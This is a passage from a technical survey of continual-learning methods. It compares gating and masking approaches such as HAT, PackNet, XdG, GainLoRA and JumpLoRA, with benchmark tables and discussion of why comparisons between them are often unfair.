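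| Network on frozen BERT | 19 products | Reviews, 200 each | Reviews, 5,000 each | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no protection | 54.0 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| Sharing module only | 83.1 | 70.9 | 85.5 | 82.8 |
| Masks only | 86.1 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Masks and sharing module (CTR) | 89.5 | 84.3 | 89.3 | 95.3 |
| Separate adapter per task | 86.0 | 76.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 |

The first row shows that a frozen backbone doesn't prevent forgetting when tasks share a trainable adapter. On the newsgroups, forgetting was 30.6 points with the unprotected adapter and 0.3 with the masked one. Pandey's shared LoRA modules also showed very little forgetting, but they had learned much less.

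Masks alone perform about as well as separate adapters, except on the reviews with 200 training examples, where they do clearly better and where reusing features from other tasks is most valuable. The sharing module accounts for most of CTR's lead over separate adapters on the review tasks but adds almost nothing on the newsgroups, whose topics have little in common. B-CL, which has an earlier sharing module, reached 88.3% on the 19 products, about a point below CTR. Most of the product test sets contain fewer than 50 sentences, so small differences on them mean little.

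The sharing module adds a small network for every task, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that its large internal representations slow training.

### Gating one LoRA module per task

Without task labels, a network with a LoRA module for each task has to decide which modules to use. Several methods simply add them all. If Δᵢ is the weight change from module i, the layer computes

output = (W + Σᵢ aᵢΔᵢ)h

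with every aᵢ equal to 1. Suppose the right module contributes 2 on an old task and a later module contributes −1.5. The total drops to 0.5. If the later module's coefficient were 0.02, the total would be 1.97.

GainLoRA, from Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, trains a small gating network for each module to compute its coefficient. The gating network averages the embeddings of the input's tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and passes the average through a few layers. The last layer produces a score b, which becomes

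a = |2σ(b) − 1|

The coefficient is 0 when b is 0 and approaches 1 as b moves away from 0 in either direction.

GainLoRA's gate for a new task should give a score of 0 on inputs from old tasks, but the old data is no longer available, so the method stores the main directions in which those inputs varied at each gating layer. Before training on the new task, it removes the part of the gate's last layer that responds to those directions, so old inputs give a score of 0. It also removes the same directions from every update during training, which keeps the score at 0.

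For example, if all old inputs lie along (1, 0), the new gate can have weights (0, w) for any w, and old inputs will score 0. A new input (1, 1) scores w, which gives a coefficient of about 0.91 when w = 3. But if a new task's inputs also lie along (1, 0), they would score 0 too, and the task's module would stay off. Liang and Li warn that such constraints may accumulate and hinder the learning of new tasks.

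The gates were added to two existing methods, O-LoRA and InfLoRA, both designed to keep each new module from interfering with earlier tasks. The table covers 15 tasks, including dialogue, summarisation and question answering. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy or overlap with a reference text. T5-Large and Llama-2 are pretrained language models.

| Method | T5-Large, score | T5-Large, forgetting | Llama-2 7B, score | Llama-2 7B, forgetting |
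|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 26.4 | 19.2 | 39.4 | 15.8 |
| O-LoRA, gates without constraints | 26.3 | 26.0 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| O-LoRA with GainLoRA | 47.8 | 2.3 | 51.1 | 5.0 |
| InfLoRA | 39.8 | 7.6 | 42.9 | 11.2 |
| InfLoRA, gates without constraints | 36.8 | 12.2 | 49.1 | 6.1 |
| InfLoRA with GainLoRA | 46.2 | 2.4 | 51.3 | 2.8 |

GainLoRA improved every combination, including on the larger Llama-2 13B, where it raised InfLoRA's score from 43.6 to 53.6. Unconstrained gates helped in only one of the four cases in the table. Most of the benefit depends on protecting the gates, because a gate that later training leaves open on old tasks is of little use. On a second sequence, made up of 15 classification tasks, T5-Large improved by only 2 to 3 points.

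*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) doesn't train its gates, so they don't need that protection. After each task, it groups the task's averaged token embeddings into clusters and stores the cluster centres. It then estimates how likely a new input is to belong to each task and blends the tasks' adapters in those proportions. The embedding layer is frozen, so later training can't shift the clusters. On the same 15 mixed tasks with T5-Large, Latent-LoRA scored 48.6 with forgetting of 0.01, while GainLoRA scored 46.8 with forgetting of 2.1 in the paper's own run. The adapters differ too, so the gating may not explain the whole difference.

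Both methods rely on tasks having different-looking inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a related failure in another type of gate, which uses the overlap between inputs to determine whether to protect old knowledge. On language models, this gate classified the domains as similar and switched the protection off, even though applying the protection without the gate reduced forgetting. As with images, similar inputs can still require conflicting answers.

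### JumpLoRA: removing small weight updates

*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that gates individual weight changes. An ordinary LoRA module changes nearly every entry of the matrix it modifies. JumpLoRA keeps an entry of the update only if its absolute value exceeds a learned threshold τ. With τ = 0.1, the updates (0.3, −0.02, 0.05, −0.4) become (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4).

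JumpLoRA trains without a threshold for the first fifth of each task, because LoRA's updates start at zero and the gate would otherwise block all learning. It then sets τ so that the number of entries that pass the threshold equals the number of LoRA parameters, which is 1.6% of the entries for a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and a rank of 8. Over the next three fifths, it blends the full and thresholded updates, gradually shifting to the thresholded one. A straight-through estimator keeps the threshold trainable.

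After each task, JumpLoRA adds the surviving changes to the backbone's weights and discards the module, so the backbone is frozen only during training on each task. At test time, JumpLoRA uses no task masks or task identity, so every task's changes apply to every input.

Dragomir and colleagues tested JumpLoRA on a T5 model with 770 million parameters, training it on 15 text-classification tasks in three different orders. JumpLoRA raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 63.8% when added to IncLoRA, which trains a new module for each task without any protection against forgetting. It raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.7% when added to ELLA, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks changed strongly. On a four-task benchmark, the gains were 9.0 points with IncLoRA and 0.6 points with ELLA.

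They attribute the improvement to tasks changing separate sets of weights. In the middle layer, the thresholds removed 87.6% of the updates with IncLoRA and 94.9% with ELLA. Among the entries that at least one of two tasks changed, the share that both changed was 0.065 with IncLoRA and 0.012 with ELLA. Random masks of the same density would give about 0.066 and 0.026. The thresholds alone therefore seem to separate tasks no better than chance, and the extra separation with ELLA probably comes from its penalty.

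Tasks can also affect each other's behaviour when they change different weights. Suppose task A changes a unit's first incoming weight and task B changes its second. If a text from task A activates both inputs, both changes affect the unit's output. Unlike HAT, JumpLoRA has no mask to remove task B's change. Sparse updates may help mainly because they alter the backbone less.

Comparison with a random mask of equal density would test whether it matters which updates are kept. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) makes this comparison for a simpler design, in which all tasks train the same fixed subset of LoRA parameters. In that study, choosing the subset by gradient size did worse than choosing it at random.

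### Features that no gate can supply

Suppose a frozen layer has two units, which compute x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂, and a new task requires distinguishing the input (1, 0) from (0, 1). Both inputs produce the same features, 1 and 2, so gates computed from these features are also the same for both inputs, as is anything a later layer can compute. A LoRA module of rank 1 can change the first unit to compute x₁ − x₂, which separates the inputs.

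Real backbones rarely lack a feature so completely, but the limit still lowers accuracy on new tasks. On the RealWorld activity data, recorded in everyday settings, the frozen network with gates reached 86.5% just after learning each person, while the fully trainable network reached 90.6%. Ghasemlou acknowledges that gating can't "invent" missing features. TauGate trailed full fine-tuning by 3.7 points on rotated digits, even though its backbone had already seen such digits. Piggyback's errors were much larger with a backbone trained only on scenes, which also suggests this limit.

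Designers then have to let some weights change. *PLATE* (2026) looks for pretrained neurons that largely duplicate others and confines the changes to these, without using any of the original training data. This leaves room to learn new features for new tasks, but only if the backbone has redundant neurons. Compressing the network removes some of them and worsens the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Most of *PLATE*'s experiments involve just two tasks, so it is unclear how many tasks the redundant neurons could support.

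## How learned gates compare with fixed, random and hard-attention baselines

Serrà and colleagues did not compare HAT with PackNet or XdG in their main experiment. When Masse and colleagues compared HAT with XdG, they left most of HAT's settings at their defaults. Studies that run several methods on the same tasks with comparable tuning are a better guide to whether learning the masks is worth the effort.

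### Random masks in recurrent networks

In *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020) gave every method the task label and searched extensively for its best settings. They used XdG's random masks with a separate output head for each task.

In one benchmark, the network reads a short binary pattern and must reproduce it with its steps in a different order for each of five tasks. In another, it classifies ten-second sound clips in ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, measured on each task just after the network learns it and again on all tasks at the end of training. The hypernetwork is a second network that generates all the main network's weights from a trainable task embedding.

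| Method | Copying, just learned | Copying, final | Sounds, just learned | Sounds, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 49.0 |
| Random masks | 99.5 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 50.9 |
| SI | 98.4 | 94.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Random masks with SI | 99.4 | 99.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| EWC | 99.9 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| Hypernetwork | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Separate networks | – | 100.0 | – | 79.1 |

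Random masks did not make the tasks hard to learn. On the sound benchmark, the masked network was nearly four points more accurate just after learning than the network with no defence against forgetting. But it then forgot almost as much, and its final accuracy was only one or two points higher on each benchmark.

XdG without stabilisation did far better on permuted MNIST, still averaging 97.1% after ten tasks. The difference may arise because all the copying tasks draw on the same patterns but require different answers, the combination that causes the most forgetting in Hiratani's model.

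Adding SI to the masks stopped the forgetting on both benchmarks. On copying, masks with SI beat SI alone by more than five points. On the sounds, they did slightly worse than SI alone because the network learned each task less well. Ehret and colleagues suggest that a masked network has too little capacity for complex data. They also chose settings by final accuracy, which may have favoured a penalty strong enough to stop the forgetting at the expense of new learning.

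A third benchmark had the network classify sequences of handwritten digits, given as pen strokes. With one digit per sequence, EWC and SI both scored above 97%. With four digits, which the network has to hold in memory together, EWC fell to 73.2% and SI to 69.6%, and random masks with SI were the best choice. The same combination was the worst on the sounds among the four methods that use a penalty to prevent forgetting (EWC, SI, the hypernetwork, and masks with SI).

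### HAT and PackNet on radar signals

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos ran 18 methods on ten radar-signal recognition tasks covering 54 signal types. Every method used the same residual network and learning rate, and six runs varied the task order. The table shows F1 scores for the setting with task labels, after one and five passes over each task's data. F1 combines missed signals and false alarms into a score out of 100. "Change" is the average change in a task's score since the network learned it.

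| Method | One pass, F1 | One pass, change | Five passes, F1 | Five passes, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2 | −47.3 | 25.3 | −60.9 |
| HAT | 50.3 | −8.7 | 60.6 | −6.6 |
| PackNet | 51.4 | +0.1 | 58.9 | +0.2 |
| EWC | 51.3 | −3.2 | 59.3 | −1.2 |
| SI | 51.3 | −0.8 | 57.3 | +0.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 52.8 | −9.8 | 67.0 | −11.1 |
| Replay of stored signals | 59.1 | −7.8 | 67.3 | −13.2 |
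| All tasks trained together | 68.1 | +9.2 | 73.0 | +1.8 |

The two mask methods, HAT and PackNet, finished close to EWC and SI, which use simple penalties. Learning without forgetting, which also stores no examples, trains the network to keep giving its old outputs on the new data. It was more than six points ahead of HAT after five passes.

HAT and PackNet reached similar final scores, but adding back what each forgot shows that HAT had initially learned each task about seven or eight points better, then lost most of that lead. HAT should not have forgotten anything, because the researchers rounded its gates to 0 or 1 after each task and used no weight decay. They did use momentum, which may have shifted its protected weights. PackNet undoes any such drift by restoring its locked weights after every step. Shared normalisation layers may also have caused HAT's forgetting. If HAT could keep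 what it learned, it might clearly beat PackNet, although the changes that caused the forgetting may also have helped it learn new tasks.

Separate networks did much better than either. After five passes, the paper's scores for networks trained on one task alone average 78.5 when weighted by the number of signal types, about 18 points above HAT. But ten copies of the network would take 148 megabytes, while HAT used 29.8 and PackNet 33.3.

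### Learned masks on images

In *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, Wang and colleagues compared HAT with three methods that learn masks over weights. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on sequences of dissimilar tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | HAT | Piggyback | SupSup | Winning SubNetworks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
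| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100, related classes grouped | 20 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| MiniImageNet | 20 | 59.8 | 73.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| Five image datasets | 5 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Average | | 73.9 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

Winning SubNetworks, which trains its weights, beat SupSup, which keeps its weights at random values, by less than a point on average, so choosing a good mask accounted for nearly all of the performance on dissimilar tasks.

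Training the weights mattered more when tasks were alike. On four sequences of handwriting and smile-recognition tasks, Winning SubNetworks averaged 76.1%, separate networks 73.3% and SupSup 69.7%. A later task can reuse weights that Winning SubNetworks trained on an earlier one, but SupSup's weights are random and never trained. Winning SubNetworks beat separate networks only on handwriting. In the two smile-recognition sequences, it matched them once and trailed them once.

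HAT's 90.4% on permuted MNIST is well below the 98.6% that Serrà and colleagues reported with 5.8 million parameters, but close to the 91.6% they reported with 0.1 million. A small network would hurt HAT in particular, because HAT locks weights faster than a weight-level mask needs to.

*Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) compares PackNet with Winning SubNetworks on 11 tasks made from CIFAR images. On the first task, PackNet scored 82.8% and Winning SubNetworks 84.0%. The gap was wider on the second task (73.1% against 83.6%) and the last (74.5% against 86.6%). A shortage of free weights is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap as early as the second task. A more likely cause is PackNet's rule that a new task must use every weight kept for earlier ones, though its pruning setting may also have been poor.

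### The methods side by side

The table combines results from Ehret and colleagues (sounds), the radar study (five passes) and Wang and colleagues (average over five image benchmarks). The number in brackets is the gap to separate networks on the same benchmark. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, and the gaps are only roughly comparable. The LXDG result comes from Tilley and colleagues and has no separate-network baseline.

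| Method | Gates act on | Gate values | How the mask is chosen | Task label at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XdG | units | binary | random draw | yes | sounds: 50.9 (−28.2) |
| XdG with SI | units | binary | random draw | yes | sounds: 64.9 (−14.2) |
| LXDG with EWC | units | real-valued, mostly near 0 or 1 | computed from the image | no | permuted MNIST: 1 point below XdG with EWC |
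| HAT | units | nearly binary, or rounded | learned with the weights | yes | radar: 60.6 (−17.9); images: 73.9 (−6.2) |
| PackNet | weights | binary | largest weights after training | yes | radar: 58.9 (−19.6) |
| Piggyback | weights | binary | learned over frozen weights | yes | images: 76.2 (−3.9) |
| SupSup | weights | binary | learned over random weights | yes, but can infer it | images: 79.0 (−1.1) |
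| Winning SubNetworks | weights | binary | learned with the weights | yes | images: 79.8 (−0.2) |

Weight-level masks do not consistently outperform unit-level masks. HAT, which masks units, and PackNet, which masks weights, performed about equally on radar signals. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* reports that its unit-level method scored 74.8% on ten TinyImageNet tasks, compared with 61.1% for the weight-level Winning SubNetworks.

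### Why the comparisons are often unfair

A baseline's score can vary more between papers than the methods' scores vary within one paper. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Winning SubNetworks scored 75.6% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 64.0% in the Shapley paper. The unit-level Shapley method scored 79.8%, which is 15.8 points above the second figure but only 4.2 above the first. The two papers may have used different networks and training schedules, so comparing a method with a baseline copied from another paper, or run carelessly, is weak evidence that the method is better.

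The choice of network can change how methods rank. On the handwriting and smile tasks, Wang and colleagues ran CAT on a small fully connected network because its code requires one, and ran Winning SubNetworks on an 18-layer residual network. CAT averaged 66.6%, almost ten points behind Winning SubNetworks. On two mixed sequences where both methods used the small network, CAT averaged 68.3% and Winning SubNetworks 67.6%. The tasks also differed, but the choice of network probably explains much of the earlier gap.

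Equal tuning does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The radar researchers chose one learning rate using the jointly trained network and applied it to every method, whether or not it suited them. They also tuned the other settings on four tasks but tested on ten. This particularly affects PackNet, because giving each task a share of the weights that works well for four tasks can leave too few for the tenth.

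Task labels can also make the comparison unfair, in a less obvious way. More than half of XdG's original advantage over plain SI came from telling the network which task it was on. Ehret and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the label to every method, but EWC and SI used it only to pick an output head. Their hidden layers still had to serve all the tasks, while a mask or a hypernetwork changes the hidden computation for each task. A fairer baseline would also feed the label into the hidden layers, as Masse and colleagues did.

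XdG's results also depend on whether it is combined with stabilisation, and CRUG's benchmark ran XdG without it. The results on sounds show that the comparison should also include SI alone.

#### What permuted MNIST leaves out

Much of the evidence for random masks comes from permuted MNIST, which *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) calls an "unrealistic best case scenario". Shuffled images look like nothing the network has seen, so it starts each task uncertain. On more natural sequences, it tends to start out confident and wrong. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measured this difference using entropy, which is higher when a network is less certain. Average entropy on the second task was 0.45 for permuted MNIST and 0.003 for Split MNIST. Confident wrong answers produce a larger error signal, which creates more pressure to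 change the old weights.

Blank pixels probably help too. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a weight from a black pixel gets no gradient. Each shuffle moves the black pixels, so different tasks mostly train different input weights, much as they would with a partial mask. This should favour any method that freezes weights or penalises changes to them, because a new task needs fewer of the weights that matter to old tasks.

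Large networks make the test easier still. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) points out that the network already learns to tell all ten digits apart on the first task. The paper recommends two hidden layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks, because with a large network the test measures little besides whether a method avoids forgetting. Masse and colleagues used 100 tasks but 2,000 units per layer.

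### When learning the mask pays

A random mask may be good enough if training can adapt the weights to it. Suppose a task needs a contribution of 2 and a random mask opens only a unit that contributes 0.5. If the unit's outgoing weight is trainable, training can quadruple it to make up the difference. If the weight is frozen, the task needs a mask that opens a more suitable unit, and random selection may well not produce one.

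*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) tested this idea in language models, though it did not study forgetting. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier words when it processes each word, and the gates controlled how much each earlier word could contribute. The table gives the perplexity of a model with 31 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

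| Training | Learned gates | Random gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and model together | 48.73 | 49.83 | 37.32 |
| Gates only, model frozen | 37.29 | 46.86 | 37.32 |

Learning the gates barely helped when the whole model was trained with them, but when the model was frozen, learned gates were almost ten points better than random ones. Aquino-Michaels calls the first result routing absorption, meaning that the model adjusts to whatever the gates do. The proposed cause is that the model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, but the experiments don't test this directly.

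The frozen result may be less impressive than it looks, because these gates were soft and could have recovered the ungated score by letting everything through. A stricter test allowed each word to draw on only 64 of 512 positions. In that test, gates trained to match the frozen model's own attention closed about 94% of the gap between random masks and the best available ones, so they had learned something useful about which positions to select.

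A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, gives the clearest support. Aquino-Michaels unfroze some of its 28 attention layers and trained them alongside the gates.

| Layers unfrozen | Learned gates | Random gates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.9 |

The learned gates' score hardly changed. The gap shrank because the model got better at working with random gates, as absorption predicts.

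When the study used hard masks in joint training, gates labelled "learned" scored 71.22 and random gates scored 71.24. The hard cut-off passed no gradient back, so the "learned" gates could not learn. Piggyback, SupSup and Winning SubNetworks avoid this problem by using the straight-through estimator.

*Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) found something similar in small language models whose weights were trained together with binary masks. With one mask per layer, perplexity was 25.0 for learned masks and 25.1 for fixed ones. With two, it was 24.5 for learned masks and 25.1 for fixed ones, so learning helped a little when each layer had two masks to combine.

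#### Does this hold for continual learning?

Ehret and colleagues' networks learned each new task well under random masks. On 100 permuted MNIST tasks, XdG's random gates combined with SI beat HAT's learned masks, and LXDG's learned gates scored at least a point below XdG's random ones. SupSup, however, needs learned masks because its weights never train. A random mask would give it only chance accuracy, but with learned masks it nearly matched separate networks.

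The comparison fails because a language model that trains once has no earlier tasks to disrupt when it adapts to its mask. In continual learning, the same adaptation changes weights that earlier tasks use. On the sound clips, the network with random masks and no penalty was the most accurate of those in the table just after learning, but nearly the least accurate at the end. A learned mask could therefore be useful even if it doesn't help with the current task, provided it steers new learning away from weights that old tasks need.

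Protecting weights also makes them less able to adapt. Early in a sequence, most weights are free, so a random mask should be good enough. Later, after a method has frozen or heavily penalised many of them, the network is more like the frozen language model, and the choice of mask should matter more. Winning SubNetworks' large lead over PackNet on 100 character tasks is consistent with this, but PackNet's masks aren't random, so the comparison doesn't test it directly. XdG with SI still performed well after 100 tasks, perhaps because its sparse masks left most hidden weights only lightly used.

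On the main dataset that Rahimi Azghan and colleagues used, gates helped a trainable backbone more than a frozen one. This seems to point the other way, but the experiment compared learned gates with no gates. Without random gates as a control, it can't show whether learning the gates mattered for either backbone.

A direct test would take only two runs of Winning SubNetworks, one as designed and one with a new random mask of the same size for each task, with the same freezing rule in both. If absorption is the right explanation, the two runs should score about the same on the first few tasks, and their scores should diverge as the free weights run out.
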